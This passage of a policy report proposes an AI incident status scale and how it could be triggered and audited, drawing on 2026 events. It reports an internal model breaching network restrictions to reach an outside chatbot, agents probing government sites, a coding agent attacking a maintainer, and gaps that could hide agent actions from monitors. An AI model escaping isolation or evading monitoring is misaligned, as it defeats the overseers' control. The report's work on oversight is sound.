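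AI assessors would face the same incentives, since nobody wants to have lowered the level to green shortly before a break-in. Measurable conditions for lowering the level would make that decision somewhat easier to defend. Separate levels for test environments and ordinary use would also help, because assessors could lower one without lowering the other.

### A pandemic declared by geography

The World Health Organization (WHO) had a different problem in 2009, because its six phases for pandemic influenza tracked how far a new virus had spread, regardless of how ill it made people. Phase 5 required sustained spread in at least two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6, a pandemic, required it in a second region as well.

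When swine flu appeared, WHO declared phase 4 on 27 April, phase 5 two days later and phase 6 on 11 June. By then it knew of nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, and most patients had recovered quickly. The declaration of phase 6 was correct by WHO's definitions, but it triggered expensive vaccine contracts that several European governments had signed, and some later tried to cancel or resell doses they did not need. Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger. An independent review in 2011 found no misconduct, but it criticised WHO for its complex phases and for lacking a consistent way to assess severity.

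Researchers later estimated that the 2009 H1N1 virus killed between 151,700 and 575,400 people in its first year, many of them young, so it would be unfair to call WHO's pandemic declaration a false alarm. Spread is also easier to observe early than severity, which may take weeks of hospital data to establish. WHO's revised 2013 guidance had four phases and advised governments to base their measures on their own risk assessments.

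An AI scale could repeat this mistake. Suppose red means that agents from four developers have acted on outside systems without permission. If one agent from each developer submitted a single unwanted web form, the level would turn red and everyone's tests would stop. Widespread minor incidents are a good reason to look for a common cause, but stopping tests should also require a high severity grade.

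The vaccine contracts also show a risk, because governments and manufacturers wrote them, not WHO. If an AI status level becomes well known, insurers and customers may write it into contracts, and the assessors will have no control over what a change of colour triggers.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Some rules link incidents directly to responses, without using colours. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. The possible outcomes are "escalate" (countries have to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer help) and "discard" (no international response is needed).

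| Criterion | What assessors ask | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | If so, escalate without waiting for proof of harm |
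| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | If so, assess them together |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 of 5? | Needed for escalation under criterion 6 |
| 6. Spread across borders | Does containing it require several countries? | With severe harm, escalate |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | A separate reason for concern |
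| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share? | If so, alert |

Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten cases, and changed individual facts to see when the outcome would change.

| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A state-linked group used Claude for cyber-espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised deepfakes, at about 6,700 images an hour at the peak | Escalate |
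| Researchers opened an exposed database of the agent platform Moltbook, which held 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
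| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A linked network of websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

An incident can be harmful and still be discarded. The criteria excluded the targeting case because it was military, and the school shooting because AI had not caused it. A public indicator should list discarded incidents with the reasons, or readers will assume that nothing worrying was left out.

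The treatment of severity is less convincing. Gomez and colleagues report that the deepfakes and the psychological harm escalated at the severity step, once assessors had grouped the individual cases. But they also report that neither reached level 4 in any single category on a scale with numerical descriptions, because such scales don't measure distress or loss of dignity well. The escalation therefore seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement of the total harm.

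The Hugging Face breach was not among the ten cases tested. It would probably escalate at the third criterion because OpenAI had lost control of its agents, so assessors would not have to wait for a damage estimate. But "loss of control" also needs a definition, because the test's example of that risk, the coding agent that attacked the maintainer, led only to an alert.

### Four designs that miss incidents

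Gomez and colleagues identify four designs in existing rules that lead to missed incidents.

Waiting for confirmed harm is a mistake when the developer can see the cause but not the result. A company may notice that its model helped someone work on a weapon but never learn what that person did next. In health law, by contrast, WHO's rules require countries to report any case of smallpox or SARS, however few people are ill.

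Judging each incident alone misses harms that build up, such as millions of deepfakes that are severe together even though each one might be moderate. By contrast, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to combine technology failures that share a root cause.

**Thresholds that nobody can test** leave developers unsure whether an incident qualifies. The EU AI Act's phrase "serious harm to a person's health" gives no measure of seriousness that a company could look for in its data. SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, are easy to test but exclude a breach that affects 10,000 people. DORA's thresholds include 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and a loss of €100,000, all of which firms can check during an incident.

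Looking for separate events fails when the harm is continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Depending on whether that counts as an incident, the alarm would either stay on constantly or miss the harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerance instead, so that an abnormal rise in the rate triggers the alarm.

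The test used ten cases that people already considered important, so it can reveal incidents that the criteria miss but gives little evidence of how often they would trigger an alarm over something trivial. The same team designed and applied the criteria, and it acknowledges that other assessors might decide some cases differently.

### What the White House has asked for

American policy in late 2026 has mostly responded to individual events. When Anthropic disclosed its visa applications and other incidents on 9 October, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. Their full statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), calls the process "not optional" and warns against late notification, but does not set a penalty,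 define an incident or give a deadline in hours or days.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, said a week later that it was working on a reporting process for companies and agencies. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the task force was considering mandatory reporting and had 120 days to make recommendations. It was created on 4 October, so the recommendations are due on 1 February 2027.

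By November the approach had softened. Officials urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage more reporting, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which cites Bloomberg. The Standard's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes a similar idea for operators of critical infrastructure and mentions progress on national standards for developers' incident reports.

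On 3 December, the six companies that had signed the White House's September accord agreed to a timetable with the first firm dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
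| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for the controls into force, and try to have independent board members meet to check that it is keeping to the accord |

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is close to what an incident indicator would track. But the pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that there is no set date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract before an auditor has examined any transcripts.

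### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI, a developer, made the most drastic responses of the year. After the Hugging Face breach, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work in which they could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release.

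OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: the breach and early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place.

The August changes included a stopping rule. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

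A real incident soon tested the rule. On 20 September an internal model that was supposed to search offline found a gap in the network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the model sent a trial question about France and then 18 requests for help with its task. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run still continued for about two and a half hours because the automatic stop failed and staff were confused about what had happened.

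OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other tool use for its most capable models. It said its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and monitoring would detect any successful attempt. Training resumed on 1 October. Exame reports an 11-day pause, which is the time from the incident to the restart. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to pause to Friday 25 September, so the wider pause may have lasted only about six days.

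OpenAI itself decided that its protections were good enough to resume training. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out, and it fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes.

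### Did a level set in advance trigger any of this?

No government or developer had adopted a status level for the field, so no such level triggered any of these decisions. The closest thing was OpenAI's capability tier for a single model.

| Decision | What prompted it | Was there a trigger set in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| White House disclosure demand, October | Anthropic's report of its own incidents | No |
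| Deadlines for auditors and controls, December | A meeting with the companies | No |
| OpenAI's summer pause | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible Critical capability | In part. The Critical tier existed already, but no rule tied a pause to an incident |
| OpenAI's September pause | A failed assumption in its safety case | Not for the wider pause. The 30-minute rule should have stopped the original run earlier |

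OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to halting development of any model that reaches the Critical tier until it has defined adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level, and it immediately added monitoring for Astra. It confirmed the level on 1 September. Acting on "cannot rule out" brought the precautions forward by 25 days. A public scheme could reasonably use the same wording for risks that are hard to reverse.

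### Automatic triggers and advisory levels

An automatic trigger takes effect as soon as the level changes. An advisory level recommends a response and leaves the decision to somebody else.

Automatic triggers hold people to what they agreed in advance, even if a manager with a release date in two weeks would rather make an exception. They also give competitors some assurance that everyone will follow the same rule.

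If a red level automatically stops work, reporting an incident honestly can be expensive for a developer. Suppose a stop would cost $200 million in delayed work, and reporting a particular incident has a 25% chance of turning the level red. Reporting then costs $50 million on average. If outsiders would discover a hidden incident only 10% of the time, hiding it is cheaper unless the fine for concealment is more than $450 million, even allowing for the same 25% chance of a stop after discovery. If outsiders would discover half of hidden incidents, the fine only has to exceed $50 million, so better outside detection can have the same effect as a much larger fine.

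Advisory levels cause less of this problem, but people can ignore them. OpenAI did pause voluntarily in the summer, and it presents the pause as an example of its commitment to slow or stop whenever it finds that going ahead poses an unacceptable safety risk. The company decides what is unacceptable, however, so nobody else could have predicted the pause or insisted on it.

Developers can also rewrite their triggers on their own, which makes those triggers closer to advisory levels than they appear. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI announced changes to its framework within weeks of the breach. It described the changes as additions, and revising a rule after an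 accident is often sensible.

Automatic rules can fail in practice, too. On 20 September OpenAI had a working monitor, a person on duty and a time limit, but the run still went on for hours. Staff should rehearse a trigger before anyone relies on it.

The best arrangement is probably a mixture, with cheap duties automatic and expensive ones subject to a quick decision.

| Response | How it should start | Reason |
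|---|---|---|
| Warning affected organisations, saving logs, searching for the same fault | Automatically, after any confirmed incident | Cheap, and urgent |
| Stopping the run involved | Automatically, unless staff clear the alarm within a set time | A false alarm costs hours |
| Stopping one developer's tests of that type | By default at red, unless a named official publishes reasons against it | Costly, but delay could be dangerous |
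| Slowing the whole field | By a government decision within a fixed deadline | Very costly, and it affects developers that did nothing wrong |

Under the third row, whoever wants to continue must justify doing so, much as banking supervisors treat a result in the yellow zone. The official can still refuse, but must do so openly.

An outside evaluator's test result or a break-in confirmed by a victim is a better trigger for burdensome automatic measures than a developer's own incident count. The developer can lower its count by searching less, but it can't easily lower the test result or hide the break-in. Incidents that a developer finds and reports itself should normally lead to investigation and repair, with penalties for hiding them or for ignoring a known fault.

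### Slowing development on a measured trigger

Several proposals go further and would slow AI development when a measurement crosses a threshold. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below them. Under the framework from Campos and colleagues, development would stop in the same circumstances. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times, and OpenAI expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

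President Trump opposes such brakes. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he told reporters in September. A slowdown that applied only to American companies would give Chinese developers time to catch up, and they might take fewer precautions. This is a serious objection to a national rule, but a much weaker one to an agreement that both countries could verify. Also in September, Trump and President Xi agreed to share information about AI dangers. An indicator that both governments trusted would be useful in that exchange, but a verified joint pause would require much more.

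Anthropic gave a similar reason for withdrawing its commitment, but about companies: if one developer pauses while others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful ones set the pace. This is a better argument for a trigger shared by developers than for having no trigger.

Some critics distrust the AI companies' motives. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asks what the companies stand to gain from warning about their own products while seeking to shape the controls. For instance, a threshold could favor the richest developers by requiring safeguards that only they can afford. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored. This possible conflict of interest is a good reason to have independent people write the thresholds, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

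A pause can also delay safety research, since researchers need advanced models to study how such models fail. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first, which is a workable way to limit that delay. A trigger should specify which activity must stop, such as training runs with tools and network access, and allow work on the repair to continue.

The weakness of the measurements is a harder objection to answer. If one company decided to search its old records, it could raise today's incident counts enough to trigger a slowdown of the whole industry. Counts from such sources should not trigger a slowdown by themselves. Capability and behaviour tests are a sounder basis because outsiders can repeat them, although models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

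The 2026 pauses don't show how disruptive a measured slowdown would be. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite the summer pause, so a delay of a few weeks was evidently manageable. A six-month stop would be harder to manage, especially if competitors did not have to stop too.

### Auditing the indicator

Someone other than the assessors should check the indicator at least once a year, starting with a replay of past incidents. To avoid hindsight, the auditors give a fresh team only what was known on each date and ask what level it would have set. In the Hugging Face case, a scale based on public reports would have reacted about eight weeks later than one based on what OpenAI's staff had seen in late May.

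OpenAI has used replay to test a monitoring system. It reran a small set of tasks in which a model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only ones of low severity. Such a test can overstate how well the new system works if its designers built it with those cases in mind, so auditors should withhold some incidents from them.

They should also replay quiet quarters, because a scale that always shows red would pass a test made up only of serious incidents. The sample also has to be fairly large. A scale that rated ten out of ten serious incidents correctly could still miss about a quarter of such incidents, at 95% confidence.

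Auditors also need a log of every override, with the level under the written rules, the level the assessors chose, their names, their reasons and the evidence they had. They can then check whether overrides mostly lower the level. If overrides were equally likely to raise or lower it, nine or more out of a set of ten would lower it only about 1% of the time. Such a pattern could mean that the assessors are giving in to pressure or that the written thresholds are too sensitive. Checking what happened after each override should help to tell which.

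A third check is whether reports fall when penalties rise. The figures below are invented.

| Evidence | Quarter before the penalty | Quarter after |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that developers reported | 20 | 10 |
| Incidents that outsiders discovered | 8 | 8 |
| Share of planted violations that monitors caught | 70% | 70% |

If agents had really become half as likely to break their limits, outsiders should have found about four incidents in the second quarter. The probability of their finding eight or more by chance would be about 5%, or somewhat higher because the estimate of four is based on a first-quarter count of only eight. The monitors are as good as before, so developers are most likely reporting less of what they notice. Auditors should also check near misses, because if those rise by ten as incidents fall by ten, staff may have relabelled incidents as near misses.

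United States officials threatened unspecified consequences in October and recommended limits on liability in November, which created a rough natural experiment. If reports rise afterwards, the softer approach may be part of the reason. But OpenAI was also reviewing its models' past activity and had told more than 100 organisations about incidents by late October, so auditors would have to separate old incidents from new ones before judging whether the softer approach had an effect.

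Finally, auditors should check that the published level carries its confidence and coverage wherever it appears. An invented example could read:

> The level is amber, with moderate confidence, mainly because two separate faults led to break-ins. The rating is based on audited figures from two of six developers and on public reports about the other four. It uses version 1.2 of the definition, and the next review is on 15 January.

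This is short enough for a news story, and it gives readers what they need to object. The auditors can compare it with what people did. If the level has been amber for a year and no developer has carried out the searches required at amber, either developers are ignoring the duties and enforcement is needed, or the duties were never worth imposing.
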